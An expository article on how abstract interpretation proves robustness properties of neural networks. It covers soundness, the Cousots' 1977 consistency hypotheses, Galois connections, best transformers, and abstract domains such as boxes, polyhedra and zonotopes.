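# Soundness in the Abstract Interpretation of Neural Networks: Abstraction and Concretisation Maps

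## What a verifier must show about a neural network

Abstract interpretation is a method for proving facts about every possible run of a program without executing each one. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 for ordinary software. Since about 2018, researchers have applied it widely to neural networks, the functions that modern artificial intelligence systems learn from data. They usually aim to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the output in some unwanted way. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier, or sometimes a certifier. Its worth depends on soundness, which means that whenever the verifier reports that a property holds, the property does hold.

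### Networks as functions

A feedforward network is a function f that takes a list of n real numbers and returns a list of m real numbers. It is a composition of simpler functions, called layers, that run one after another without loops. Most of the theory needs only two kinds of layer. An affine map x ↦ Wx + b multiplies its input by a matrix W of fixed weights and adds a vector b of fixed constants. An activation function then acts on each number separately. The most common one in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first example in Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a single input and computes max(0, 2x + 1), an affine map followed by a ReLU. Verification starts after training has fixed the weights and constants, so f does not change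 while it is being verified.

A slightly larger network is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong in an analysis:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

The network's first affine map turns x into the pair (x, −x), a ReLU acts on each entry, and a second affine map adds the results. The input 0.4 becomes (0.4, −0.4), then (0.4, 0), then 0.4. The input −0.4 becomes (−0.4, 0.4), then (0, 0.4), then 0.4. So the network computes the absolute value |x|. Both endpoints of the input interval [−1, 1] give 1, the midpoint gives 0, and the true range of outputs is [0, 1].

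Practical networks have the same structure with far more numbers. A classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, takes 784 pixel intensities between 0 and 1, returns ten scores, and predicts the digit with the highest score. Throughout, f stands for the function in exact real arithmetic. A computer running the network rounds at each step, so it computes a slightly different function.

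### Robustness properties

Nobody can write down a mathematical definition of "correctly recognises a cat", and Albarghouthi concludes that full correctness is an unrealistic target for networks that perform such tasks. Verifiers therefore check narrower properties. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018), which brought abstract interpretation to convolutional image classifiers, defines a robustness property as a pair (X, C), where X is a region of inputs and C is a set of allowed outputs. The network satisfies the property if f(x) lies in C for every x in X. Other authors call X the precondition and C the postcondition.

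X is most often a perturbation region, which contains a known input c and everything close to it. Commonly, each coordinate may move by at most some ε, so X contains every x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for all i. If a classifier labels c as a 7, C is the set of score lists in which 7 has the highest score. The region can also represent a particular kind of disturbance. Gehr and colleagues study brightening, in which any pixel with intensity at least 1 − δ may rise to any value up to 1 while the others stay fixed. With δ = 0.2 and a three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9), the first pixel is fixed, the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1].

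The same form covers claims unrelated to images. One much-studied network advises an aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It scores each possible manoeuvre and recommends the one with the lowest score. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues stated the property that the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 whenever the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft's own speed is high.

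A proof of (X, C) establishes only that property. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but nearly useless. Proving a property for the neighbourhood of one test image also does not prove it for any other neighbourhood. Albarghouthi argues that choosing the right properties is harder than verifying them.

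### Why samples leave the question open

Running the network on many inputs from X can refute a property, since one output outside C is enough, but it cannot prove the property. For example, take C to be all outputs of at least 0.5 for the absolute-value network. Both endpoints give 1 and pass, as does every other input at least 0.5 from zero, but the property is false because f(0) = 0.

Random sampling can miss every failing input even when many samples are taken. If C requires outputs of at least 0.001, the failing inputs make up one thousandth of the interval, and 1,000 independent random samples miss all of them about 37% of the time. If C requires only that the output be positive, a single input fails, and a random draw from the continuous interval hits it with probability zero. Sampling is much less effective in high dimensions. If the failing inputs fill a cube with half the side length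 of the cube of perturbations around an MNIST image, they make up only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or roughly one part in 10²³⁶.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would alter the label a trained network gave it. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. For two small digit classifiers, changes averaging 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a larger standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on either network, so a test using that noise would have passed both. Noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% and 4.3% of images. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds.

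Exhaustive testing would answer the question in principle, since a computer stores each pixel in finitely many bits, but there are too many cases to test. Gehr and colleagues counted more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ brightened versions of a single image of an 8, in which 84 pixels were bright enough to change and each pixel was stored as a 64-bit number.

Some verifiers treat the network as a black box, collect outputs for inputs drawn from X, and derive a probabilistic guarantee. This may be the only option when the model's weights are secret. But even if failures are rare under random sampling, an attacker may still be able to find one by optimisation, as happened with the digit classifiers. A verifier has to use the weights to exclude every failure.

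### Sets in place of single inputs

The way forward is to apply the network to the whole region at once. For any set S of inputs, define

f(S) = {f(x) : x in S}.

This operation on sets is the concrete transformer of f. Each layer also has a concrete transformer, and applying these to S in order gives f(S). The robustness property can then be written as f(X) ⊆ C, which means that every member of f(X) is also in C.

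Inclusion puts sets in an order, from smaller to larger, though many pairs are not comparable at all. The concrete transformer respects this order: if S ⊆ T then f(S) ⊆ f(T). The proof takes one line. Any output in f(S) comes from some x in S, that x is also in T, and so the output is in f(T). Mathematicians call this property monotonicity. (It concerns sets; the function |x| itself falls and then rises.)

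Testing a network on a finite sample S ⊆ X computes f(S), which is a subset of f(X) by monotonicity. For the absolute-value network, f({−1, 1}) = {1} while f([−1, 1]) = [0, 1]. Outputs that the sample misses may still violate C, so a proof needs a set that contains all of f(X).

Computing f(X) exactly is easy for the small network. The first affine map sends [−1, 1] to the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The ReLUs fold that segment into an L shape, with one arm from (0, 1) to the origin and the other from the origin to (1, 0). Adding the two coordinates sends each arm onto [0, 1]. Exact computation can become harder with more ReLUs, because each ReLU follows one formula for positive inputs and another for negative ones. With k ReLUs there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of formulas, and each combination may contribute its own piece to the output set.

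Verifiers based on abstract interpretation therefore compute a larger and simpler set. An overapproximation of f(X) is any set B with f(X) ⊆ B. If B ⊆ C, then f(X) ⊆ C and the property holds. Urban's (2025) lecture slides, *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a shopping bill. Four items cost €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85. Rounding each price up gives 10 + 40 + 25 + 5 = €80, against a true total of €75.60. A shopper can conclude from the rounded total that €80 is enough, but not that €78 is, even though €78 also covers the bill.

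Suppose an analysis of the absolute-value network returned B = [0, 1.2]. This would prove that outputs never exceed 1.5, but not that they never exceed 1.1. The bound of 1.1 also holds, but B contains larger numbers, such as 1.15, that no input produces.

Overapproximation also works one layer at a time. In a network with two layers, f₁ and then f₂, if B₁ contains f₁(X), then by monotonicity f₂(B₁) contains f₂(f₁(X)), so any set B₂ that contains f₂(B₁) also contains every true output. The same argument extends to any number of layers. An analysis can therefore simplify the set after each layer without losing an output, provided each simplification only adds points. In abstract interpretation, the simpler sets come from a fixed family of descriptions, with one map from sets to descriptions and another from descriptions to sets.

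The added points can prevent an analysis from proving a true bound, as an example from Gehr and colleagues shows. The example uses the affine map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). For the four inputs (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), the first output coordinate is −1, 1, −1 and 2, so it is never below −2. The smallest axis-aligned rectangle around these inputs has x₁ from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3. It also contains the point (0, 3), which the map sends to a point whose first coordinate is −3. An analysis that starts from the rectangle therefore cannot prove the bound of −2. Gehr and colleagues show two tighter shapes that are precise enough to prove it.

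### Three verdicts and two kinds of error

A verifier can return one of three verdicts on a property: "proved" if it has established f(X) ⊆ C, "refuted" if it has found a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside C), and "unknown" if it has done neither. In the file format of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, the specification describes a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour, so "unsat" (no input satisfies this description) means that the property is proved.

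*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard definitions and notes that some of the literature uses other terms. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network predictions, puts this in terms of errors. Soundness rules out false positives and completeness rules out false negatives, where a positive is the verdict "proved".

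Either condition alone is trivial to meet, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Szász and colleagues give a less trivial example of a complete but unsound verifier, a search for adversarial examples that reports "true" whenever it finds none. The search is complete because it always reports "true" when no adversarial example exists, but it is unsound because it may miss one that does exist.

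A sound verifier therefore never reports "proved" for a false property, but it may fail to prove a true one. Soundness sets no limit on how many points the analysis adds, and so none on how often true properties go unproved. An "unknown" is no evidence of a fault in the network. If B extends outside C, the points outside C may be real outputs or points the analysis added, like the corner of the rectangle. Urban's slides call the second case a "false alarm".

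A wrong "refuted" is a lesser worry, because the verdict comes with an input that anyone can check by running the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that rely on this asymmetry. The organisers generally do not know in advance which properties are true, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample that is confirmed by running the network. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. Under these rules, a false "proved" is penalised only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

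Robustness of feedforward ReLU networks is decidable, so a verifier for them can be both sound and complete, meaning that it proves every true robustness property given enough time. But the problem is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed in 2017, and every known method for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Singh and colleagues note that no complete procedure exists for arbitrary networks and properties. In practice, even complete verifiers are run with time limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses a leading verifier to check simplified versions of networks, capped part of each query's search at 45 seconds. In its main robustness experiments, about 1% of cases timed out on MNIST and 5% on TaxiNet, and these count as "unknown".

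Abstract interpretation gives up completeness so that it can scale to large networks. Singh and colleagues report analyses of networks with up to a million neurons, or more than 100 layers. Many complete verifiers use such an analysis as a subroutine. When it returns "unknown", they split the problem into smaller cases and analyse each one.

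## 1977: abstraction, concretisation and consistency

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) begins with two calculations, −1515 × 17 and −1515 + 17, in which each number is replaced by its sign. The product is (−), because a negative number times a positive one is always negative, so there is no need to work out that it equals −25,755. The sum is (±), because a negative number plus a positive one can have either sign. Both results are correct, but the second is uninformative because (±) covers every number, even though the true sum, −1498, is negative.

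### Why the rule of signs needed a proof

Cousot's *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* (2019) traces rules for signs to the seventh-century Indian mathematician Brahmagupta, who stated separate rules for zero. The Cousots took their example from a 1972 paper by Michel Sintzoff. Sintzoff gave the sign "pos" to 0 and the positive integers, gave "neg" to the negative integers, and included the rule pos × neg = neg. This rule fails for 0 × (−1), because it yields neg but the product is 0, whose sign is pos.

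Where the mistake lies depends on what "pos" means. If it means zero and the positive numbers, as in Cousot's 2019 account, the rule for pos × neg is wrong. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 2014) instead takes "pos" to mean strictly positive, so all the multiplication rules are right and the mistake is to give zero the sign pos. We can check a table of rules only after defining which set of numbers each sign describes.

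The idea of running a program on descriptions of values predates 1977. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, name Peter Naur's method for checking operand types in Algol programs as an ancestor. It evaluated each expression with descriptions of the operands "instead of with values". But designers of such analyses commonly postulated their equations without relating them to what a program does when it runs. Cousot, in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, recalls that he and Radhia Cousot found errors in several of the earlier papers, including Sintzoff's, and that their own work differed in having a general proof of correctness. They first wrote out the proof in 1975, in a 126-page report in French that by his account had no impact. The 1977 paper generalised the theory, and its section 6, "Consistent Abstract Interpretations", contains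 the conditions that matter for neural networks.

### At least the reachable states, but not only those

The 1977 paper represents programs as flowcharts, and a state gives the current value of every variable. The reachable states at a point in the flowchart are those in which some execution arrives there. An exact description would contain all of these states and no others. The Cousots require a description to contain all the reachable states but allow it to include unreachable ones.

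The two demands differ in importance, as an example from compilers shows. A compiler might remove the check that an array index is not negative whenever an analysis describes the index as zero or more. If the description leaves out a reachable state in which the index is −1, the program may read memory outside the array. If the description includes an unreachable state in which the index is −1, the compiler keeps an unnecessary check and the program runs slightly slower.

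An analysis has to give up the second demand because no algorithm can meet both for every program. If an analysis always halted with exactly the reachable states, it could decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given point, and Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for such questions. The exact output sets of feedforward ReLU networks are computable, but the amount of computation required leads to the same choice.

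An analysis that includes only reachable states, but may miss some, gives an underapproximation, as testing does. An analysis can also give neither an overapproximation nor an underapproximation, in which case its result supports no claim about all executions. Cousot and Cousot describe commercial tools that follow each loop for just two iterations, which loses reachable states, and approximate the states along the way, which adds unreachable ones.

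### The two maps

Cousot's 2019 introduction repairs the rule of signs by using eight descriptions of integers instead of three. The concretisation function γ sends each description to the set it stands for:

| Abstract element a | Concrete set γ(a) |
|---|---|
| ⊥ | the empty set |
| <0 | all negative integers |
| =0 | {0} |
| >0 | all positive integers |
| ≤0 | zero and all negative integers |
| ≠0 | all integers except zero |
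| ≥0 | zero and all positive integers |
| ⊤ | all integers |

The element ⊥ describes a variable at a point that no execution reaches, and ⊤ carries no information. A description a is at least as precise as b, written a ⊑ b, when γ(a) ⊆ γ(b). So >0 ⊑ ≥0 ⊑ ⊤, while ≤0 and ≥0 are incomparable.

The abstraction function α goes the other way, from a set of integers to the most precise description that covers it. The descriptions >0, ≠0, ≥0 and ⊤ all cover the set of odd positive integers {1, 3, 5, …}. The most precise of these is >0, so α maps the set to >0.

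Intervals work in the same way. The concretisation γ maps [l, u] to the set of all numbers from l to u, and α maps a set to the smallest interval containing it, with infinite bounds where the set is unbounded. For example, α maps {−1, 0, 4} to [−1, 4], and γ maps that interval to the set of all numbers from −1 to 4. Applying α and then γ has added points to the original set and removed none.

### Hypotheses 6.0 to 6.5

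The Cousots' goal, which they number 6.0, is for the finished analysis to satisfy R ⊆ γ(a) and α(R) ⊑ a at every program point, where R is the set of states reachable at that point and a is the description computed for it. They call such an analysis "consistent" with the program's actual semantics. In his retrospective, Cousot explains the term as soundness, and "sound" is the term still used. The Cousots were already using it throughout their papers by 1992. It is also less ambiguous, since logicians call a theory consistent when it contains no contradiction.

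Nobody can check condition 6.0 directly, because R is the very set that is too hard to compute. The Cousots therefore derive it from five hypotheses about the two maps and about single program steps. In modern notation, with S and T for sets of concrete values, a and b for abstract elements, f for the effect of one step and f# for the abstract transformer that stands in for it, the hypotheses are:

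- **6.1 and 6.2.** α maps every concrete set to an abstract element, γ maps every abstract element to a concrete set, and both preserve order: S ⊆ T implies α(S) ⊑ α(T), and a ⊑ b implies γ(a) ⊆ γ(b).
- **6.3.** α(γ(a)) = a for every a.
- **6.4.** S ⊆ γ(α(S)) for every S.
- **6.5.** f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every a.

Order preservation lets an analysis safely replace a description with a vaguer one, because if a covers the reachable states and a ⊑ b, then b covers them too. Analyses use this property whenever they merge the results of two branches or simplify a description that has become too detailed.

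Hypothesis 6.3 implies that no two distinct abstract elements have the same concretisation, because if γ(a) = γ(b), then a = α(γ(a)) = α(γ(b)) = b. Intervals with arbitrary real bounds violate this condition when the values they describe are integers, because [0, 1] and [0, 1.5] both represent {0, 1}.

Hypothesis 6.4, S ⊆ γ(α(S)), permits approximation. Abstracting a set S and then concretising the result can add elements but never remove any, so γ(α(S)) contains at least the elements of S. The hypotheses do not include the reverse inclusion, γ(α(S)) ⊆ S, which would require γ(α(S)) to contain only elements of S.

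The first four hypotheses do not involve the program, so a designer can prove them once for signs or intervals and reuse the result for every program. Hypothesis 6.5 must hold for each operation the program performs, such as an addition, a test or a multiplication by a matrix. Sintzoff's table does not satisfy it. If pos stands for the integers zero and above, multiplying 0 by a negative integer gives 0, which lies outside γ(neg).

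### Galois connections

Hypotheses 6.1 to 6.4 combine into a single statement. The maps α and γ form a Galois connection when, for every concrete set S and every abstract element a,

α(S) ⊑ a if and only if S ⊆ γ(a).

We can check that a covers S by abstracting S and comparing the two descriptions, or by concretising a and comparing the two sets. In a Galois connection the two checks always agree.

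To derive this from the hypotheses, suppose first that α(S) ⊑ a. Since γ preserves order, γ(α(S)) ⊆ γ(a). By 6.4, S ⊆ γ(α(S)), so S ⊆ γ(a). Now suppose that S ⊆ γ(a). Since α preserves order, α(S) ⊑ α(γ(a)). By 6.3, α(γ(a)) = a, so α(S) ⊑ a.

Most of the hypotheses also follow from the definition. Choosing a = α(S) makes the left side true, so the right side gives S ⊆ γ(α(S)), which is 6.4. Choosing S = γ(a) makes the right side true, so the left side gives α(γ(a)) ⊑ a. The preservation of order follows too. Cousot and Cousot (1992) prove this in a footnote to *Abstract Interpretation Frameworks*, where they admit that an earlier definition of theirs had required it unnecessarily. If S ⊆ T, then S ⊆ T ⊆ γ(α(T)), so α(S) ⊑ α(T) by the definition. A similar argument works for γ.

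The definition of a Galois connection does not imply the equality in 6.3, since α(γ(a)) may be strictly more precise than a. For sets of integers, for example, α(γ([0, 1.5])) = [0, 1]. The 1977 hypotheses therefore describe a special case, which later authors call a Galois insertion. The Cousots did not recognise the structure at the time. Cousot explains that they had not yet reached the section on Galois connections in Garrett Birkhoff's book on lattice theory.

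A Galois connection guarantees that every set S has a best description, α(S). By 6.4, α(S) covers S, and if another element a covers S, so that S ⊆ γ(a), then α(S) ⊑ a. α(S) is therefore at least as precise as every other sound description of S. *Systematic Design of Program Analysis Frameworks* (1979), the Cousots' next major paper, made this property central as a "very reasonable" assumption, though it fails for some useful families of shapes, including polyhedra.

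### Two equivalent forms of the local condition

The condition on single steps comes in two forms. The concretisation form is hypothesis 6.5 as stated above:

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every abstract element a.

The abstraction form starts from a set of values instead:

α(f(S)) ⊑ f#(α(S)) for every concrete set S.

Squaring, with intervals as the descriptions, illustrates both forms. Let f# send [−1, 2] to [0, 4]. The squares of all numbers from −1 to 2 fill exactly [0, 4], so the concretisation form holds for this interval. For the abstraction form, take S = {−1, 2}. Squaring gives {1, 4}, whose abstraction is [1, 4]. Abstracting first gives [−1, 2], which f# sends to [0, 4], and [1, 4] ⊑ [0, 4] as required. Abstracting first is less precise because it adds the numbers between −1 and 2, including 0, before squaring.

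The concretisation form implies the abstraction form. For any set S, 6.4 gives S ⊆ γ(α(S)). Since f preserves inclusion between sets, f(S) ⊆ f(γ(α(S))). The concretisation form, with α(S) in place of a, gives f(γ(α(S))) ⊆ γ(f#(α(S))). Together these yield f(S) ⊆ γ(f#(α(S))), and the Galois connection turns this into α(f(S)) ⊑ f#(α(S)). This half of the proof assumes neither that α(γ(a)) = a nor that f# preserves order.

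**From the abstraction form to the concretisation form.** Take any abstract element a and let S = γ(a). The abstraction form gives

α(f(γ(a))) ⊑ f#(α(γ(a))).

The goal has f#(a) on the right, so the proof must replace α(γ(a)) with a. Under hypothesis 6.3 the two are equal. A general Galois connection gives only α(γ(a)) ⊑ a, so the step also requires f# to be monotone, which gives f#(α(γ(a))) ⊑ f#(a). In either case α(f(γ(a))) ⊑ f#(a), which is equivalent to f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) by the Galois connection.

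If both 6.3 and monotonicity fail, the equivalence can fail too. Suppose intervals with real bounds describe sets of integers, and f is the identity function. Suppose also that a programming mistake makes f# map [0, 1.5] to [0, 0] but leave every other interval unchanged. The abstraction form still holds for every set S, because α only produces intervals with integer or infinite bounds, so it never produces [0, 1.5]. The concretisation form fails at [0, 1.5] because this interval represents {0, 1}, while the result [0, 0] represents only {0} and so omits the output 1.

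This mistake could well occur in an analysis. After the first step, each abstract transformer takes the previous one's output as its input, and this need not be a description that α produces. The concretisation form covers every abstract element that could be an input, so it is the safer definition of a sound transformer when 6.3 is in doubt.

### The best transformer

The two maps also yield a sound transformer for any f. Starting from a description a, take the set it stands for, apply f to the whole set, and abstract the result:

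a ↦ α(f(γ(a))), or α∘f∘γ for short.

This transformer is sound because, by 6.4, the set f(γ(a)) lies inside the concretisation of its own abstraction. It is also the most precise sound transformer. To see this, put f(γ(a)) in the place of S and f#(a) in the place of a in the definition of a Galois connection:

α(f(γ(a))) ⊑ f#(a) if and only if f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The right-hand side is the local soundness condition, and the left-hand side compares f# with the best transformer, α∘f∘γ. So a transformer is sound exactly when, on every input, its result is the same as the best transformer's or less precise. If its result on some input is more precise or incomparable, it omits an output that f can produce.

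Cousot reports that the 1975 proof already stated local soundness as a comparison of this kind, with α∘f∘γ as the smaller side. The 1977 paper left the best transformer implicit, and the Cousots made it prominent in 1979.

In his 2019 introduction, Cousot uses the formula to calculate a table for subtraction on the eight signs. For a negative number minus a number that is zero or more, the possible results are exactly the negative integers, so the entry is <0. For two numbers that are each zero or more, the difference can be any integer, so the entry is ⊤. The full table has 64 entries, and a proof checker can verify each calculation. Cousot (1996) calls the approach constructive because, once someone has chosen the program's semantics and the abstraction, the best abstract operations follow by calculation.

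The same calculation corrects Sintzoff's rule. Pos stands for zero and above, so the products of pos and neg are zero and the negative integers. Neither of Sintzoff's two signs covers that set, so the best result is "pos or neg". Sintzoff's result, neg, was more precise than the best transformer's and therefore unsound. In the eight-sign domain the best result is ≤0, which keeps most of the information.

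The best transformer is best only among the available descriptions, so its result can still include many values that cannot occur, as the sum −1515 + 17 shows. It is also best only for the function to which it is applied, so steps that are each as precise as possible can still combine into a result that carries no information. For x − x with x positive, the true result is always 0, and the best transformer for the whole expression returns =0. An analysis that treats the expression as a general subtraction looks up >0 minus >0 and gets ⊤, because the table does not record that both operands are the same number.

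The formula α∘f∘γ is a specification, not a program. A description usually stands for infinitely many values, so a computer cannot evaluate the formula by listing them. An analysis designer must find an equivalent rule that works directly on descriptions, or use a less precise rule and prove it sound.

### Consistent with which semantics

Consistency relates two interpretations of a program, and the more concrete one can itself be abstract. Cousot and Cousot showed in 1977 that the results of an abstract interpretation are consistent with those of any suitably related, more refined interpretation. They treat consistency with the program's formal semantics as a special case. A designer can therefore justify an analysis in stages. If an interval analysis covers every reachable state, and a sign analysis covers every value in the intervals, then the sign analysis covers every reachable state.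 This argument requires only that inclusion is transitive and that the concretisation from intervals to sets preserves order.

A proof also establishes soundness only for the concrete semantics it assumes. Cousot's subtraction table is sound for mathematical integers, but he points out that it is incorrect for machine integers. In the table, zero minus a negative number is positive. A 32-bit Java integer ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the smallest value has no positive counterpart, and negating it returns the same negative number. A Java method that computes absolute values by negating negative inputs therefore returns a negative result for this value. Hypothesis 6.5 no longer holds because the same table is now paired with a different function f.

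### From single steps to whole programs

For a program that runs f₁ and then f₂, local consistency gives global consistency by the same chain of inclusions as for the layers of a network, so initial states in γ(a) lead to final states in γ(f₂#(f₁#(a))). Loops are harder to handle because the number of steps is not known in advance. Cousot illustrates this with a program that sets i to 1 and then adds 1 to i as long as i < m, where m is an integer constant assumed to be at least 1.

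Let R be the set of values that i can have when the program tests the condition i < m. A value gets into R either because the loop is starting or because a previous pass through the loop produced it:

R = {1} ∪ {i + 1 : i ∈ R and i < m}.

R appears on both sides of the equation. If we write F(R) for the right-hand side, the equation becomes R = F(R), and any set that satisfies it is a fixpoint of F. The smallest fixpoint, {1, 2, …, m}, is exactly the set of reachable values. Other fixpoints, such as the set of all integers up to m, contain all the reachable values and some unreachable ones.

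An interval analysis can look for a fixpoint by repeatedly applying F#, the abstract version of F. It obtains [1, 1], then [1, 2], then [1, 3], and reaches [1, m] only after m rounds. This is impractical if m is in the billions, and for some programs the intervals never stop growing. The Cousots' remedy is widening, which replaces any bound that is still changing with its extreme value. Here it replaces [1, 3] with [1, max], where max is the largest integer the machine can store. Applying F# once more gives [1, m], because the test i < m removes values of m and above before the addition. Since [1, m] lies inside [1, max], the analysis can stop.

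The stopping test is F#(a) ⊑ a, and any a that passes it satisfies the global condition 6.0. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Let R₀ be the empty set and let Rₙ₊₁ = F(Rₙ), so that every reachable value belongs to some Rₙ. The empty set lies inside γ(a). If Rₙ ⊆ γ(a), then

Rₙ₊₁ = F(Rₙ) ⊆ F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)) ⊆ γ(a).

The first inclusion holds because F gives more outputs for more inputs, the second is local consistency, and the third follows from the stopping test because γ preserves order. The argument does not depend on how the analysis found a, so widening can guess freely, provided that the analysis checks the guess with F#.

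Applying F# to a again is also safe, since R = F(R) ⊆ F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)). In the example, this improves [1, max] to [1, m]. The loop ends only when i is at least m, so the analysis proves that i equals m on exit.

A feedforward network has no loops, so there is no such equation to solve. The analysis applies one abstract transformer per layer in a single pass, with no widening or stopping test. Local consistency (6.5) for each layer is the only 1977 hypothesis needed for soundness. The analysis also needs an initial description a such that γ(a) contains the input region X, and neither condition involves α.

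## 1978 to 1992: shapes with no best abstraction

The soundness argument for a feedforward network uses γ but not α, so it does not need a Galois connection. A Galois connection requires every set to have a best description, and many useful abstract domains (the families of descriptions that analyses compute with) do not provide one. Three domains dominate work on neural networks: boxes (one interval per neuron), zonotopes, and linear bounds. Only boxes satisfy the 1977 hypotheses, but the other two are usually more precise.

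### A disc has no smallest polygon

The first such domain appeared in 1978, a year after the founding paper, when Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs described the possible values of a program's variables by convex polyhedra. A convex polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, such as x + 2y ≤ 5. In the plane it is a polygon, possibly unbounded. Unlike intervals, polyhedra can express relations between variables. Cousot recalls that the results were surprisingly precise, because the analysis discovered linear relations between variables that never occur in the same statement.

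A finite set of points has a smallest enclosing polyhedron, its convex hull, but a sphere has none, as Cousot and Cousot pointed out in 1992. The two-dimensional case shows why. Let D be a disc and P any polygon that contains it. P has finitely many straight sides, so it cannot equal D and must contain some point v outside D. The tangent to D at the point nearest to v has D on one side and v on the other, so adding the tangent's inequality to P gives a smaller polygon that still contains D. Since this works for any P, no polygon containing D is the smallest.

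For a disc D of radius 1, the enclosing square has area 4, the regular octagon 3.31, the 16-sided polygon 3.18 and the 32-sided polygon 3.15. The areas approach π, about 3.14, without reaching it. No polygon can serve as α(D), so sets and polyhedra do not form a Galois connection.

According to lecture slides by Cousot, a set S has a best description exactly when the domain can describe the intersection of all descriptions that cover S. This is because a best description must cover S and lie inside every other description that does. The intersection of all polygons around a disc is the disc itself, which is not a polygon, so the disc has no best polygon. The intersection of any collection of boxes is again a box (possibly empty, or with infinite bounds), so every set has a best box. The best box for the disc is the square of area 4, a much looser fit than polygons can achieve.

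When X is a box and f is a ReLU network, the convex hull of f(X) is a polyhedron, not a disc, because the network's layers stretch, fold and flatten shapes with flat sides. Discs do occur as input regions, for example when X contains every input within a given straight-line distance of an image. Working with polyhedra takes a lot of computation, as Gu, Singh and Singh note in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), so network verifiers usually use simpler shapes such as zonotopes. Even a triangle has no best abstraction as a zonotope.

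### A triangle has no smallest zonotope

A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map. Each of its points is a fixed centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and each weight ranges independently over [−1, 1]. Gehr and colleagues use this one to enclose the four inputs (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2):

(1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃).

The weight ε₁ occurs in both coordinates, so they can't vary independently. The first coordinate is 0 only if ε₁ = −1, and the second is 3 only if ε₁ = 1, so the zonotope excludes (0, 3), the point that spoiled the analysis with a rectangle. *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) built a domain for ordinary programs from zonotopes and proved its operations correct.

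Reversing the sign of every weight moves a point to the opposite side of the centre, so every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The corners of a polygon with this symmetry come in opposite pairs, so a triangle, which has three corners, is not a zonotope.

The absolute-value network produces this difficulty. Its two hidden neurons compute y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). As x ranges over [−1, 1], the pair (y₁, y₂) traces an L with arms from the origin to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Zonotopes are convex, so any zonotope that covers the L also covers the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

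A fourth corner completes the triangle to a parallelogram, which is a zonotope with two vectors. There are three ways to do this:

- The corner (1, 1) gives the square 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1.
- The corner (−1, 1) gives 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.
- The corner (1, −1) gives 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.

Any point in all three parallelograms satisfies y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, so their intersection is the triangle. A smallest enclosing zonotope would contain the triangle and lie inside all three parallelograms, so it would equal the triangle. The triangle is not a zonotope, so no smallest enclosing zonotope exists.

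Any polygon around the disc can be made smaller and still cover it, but no smaller zonotope inside the square covers the triangle. Such a zonotope would contain (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), along with their reflections through its centre. These reflections all lie in the square only if the centre is (½, ½). The reflection of (0, 0) is then (1, 1), so the zonotope contains all four corners and is the whole square. The other two parallelograms are minimal in the same sense. Cousot and Cousot list both kinds of failure, where an abstraction can always be improved and where there are several incomparable candidates.

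Linear-bound domains fail in the second way. They store one lower and one upper linear bound for each neuron. If y = ReLU(x) and x ranges over [−1, 1], then y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are both valid lower bounds. The first is tighter for negative x and the second for positive x, but the domain can store only one.

### The frameworks of 1992

Cousot and Halbwachs had justified their polyhedra with the concretisation map γ alone. Cousot recalls that as more examples without a best abstraction turned up, he and Radhia Cousot set out several weaker models in *Abstract Interpretation Frameworks*. A designer whose domain lacks best abstractions can change the domain or do without them.

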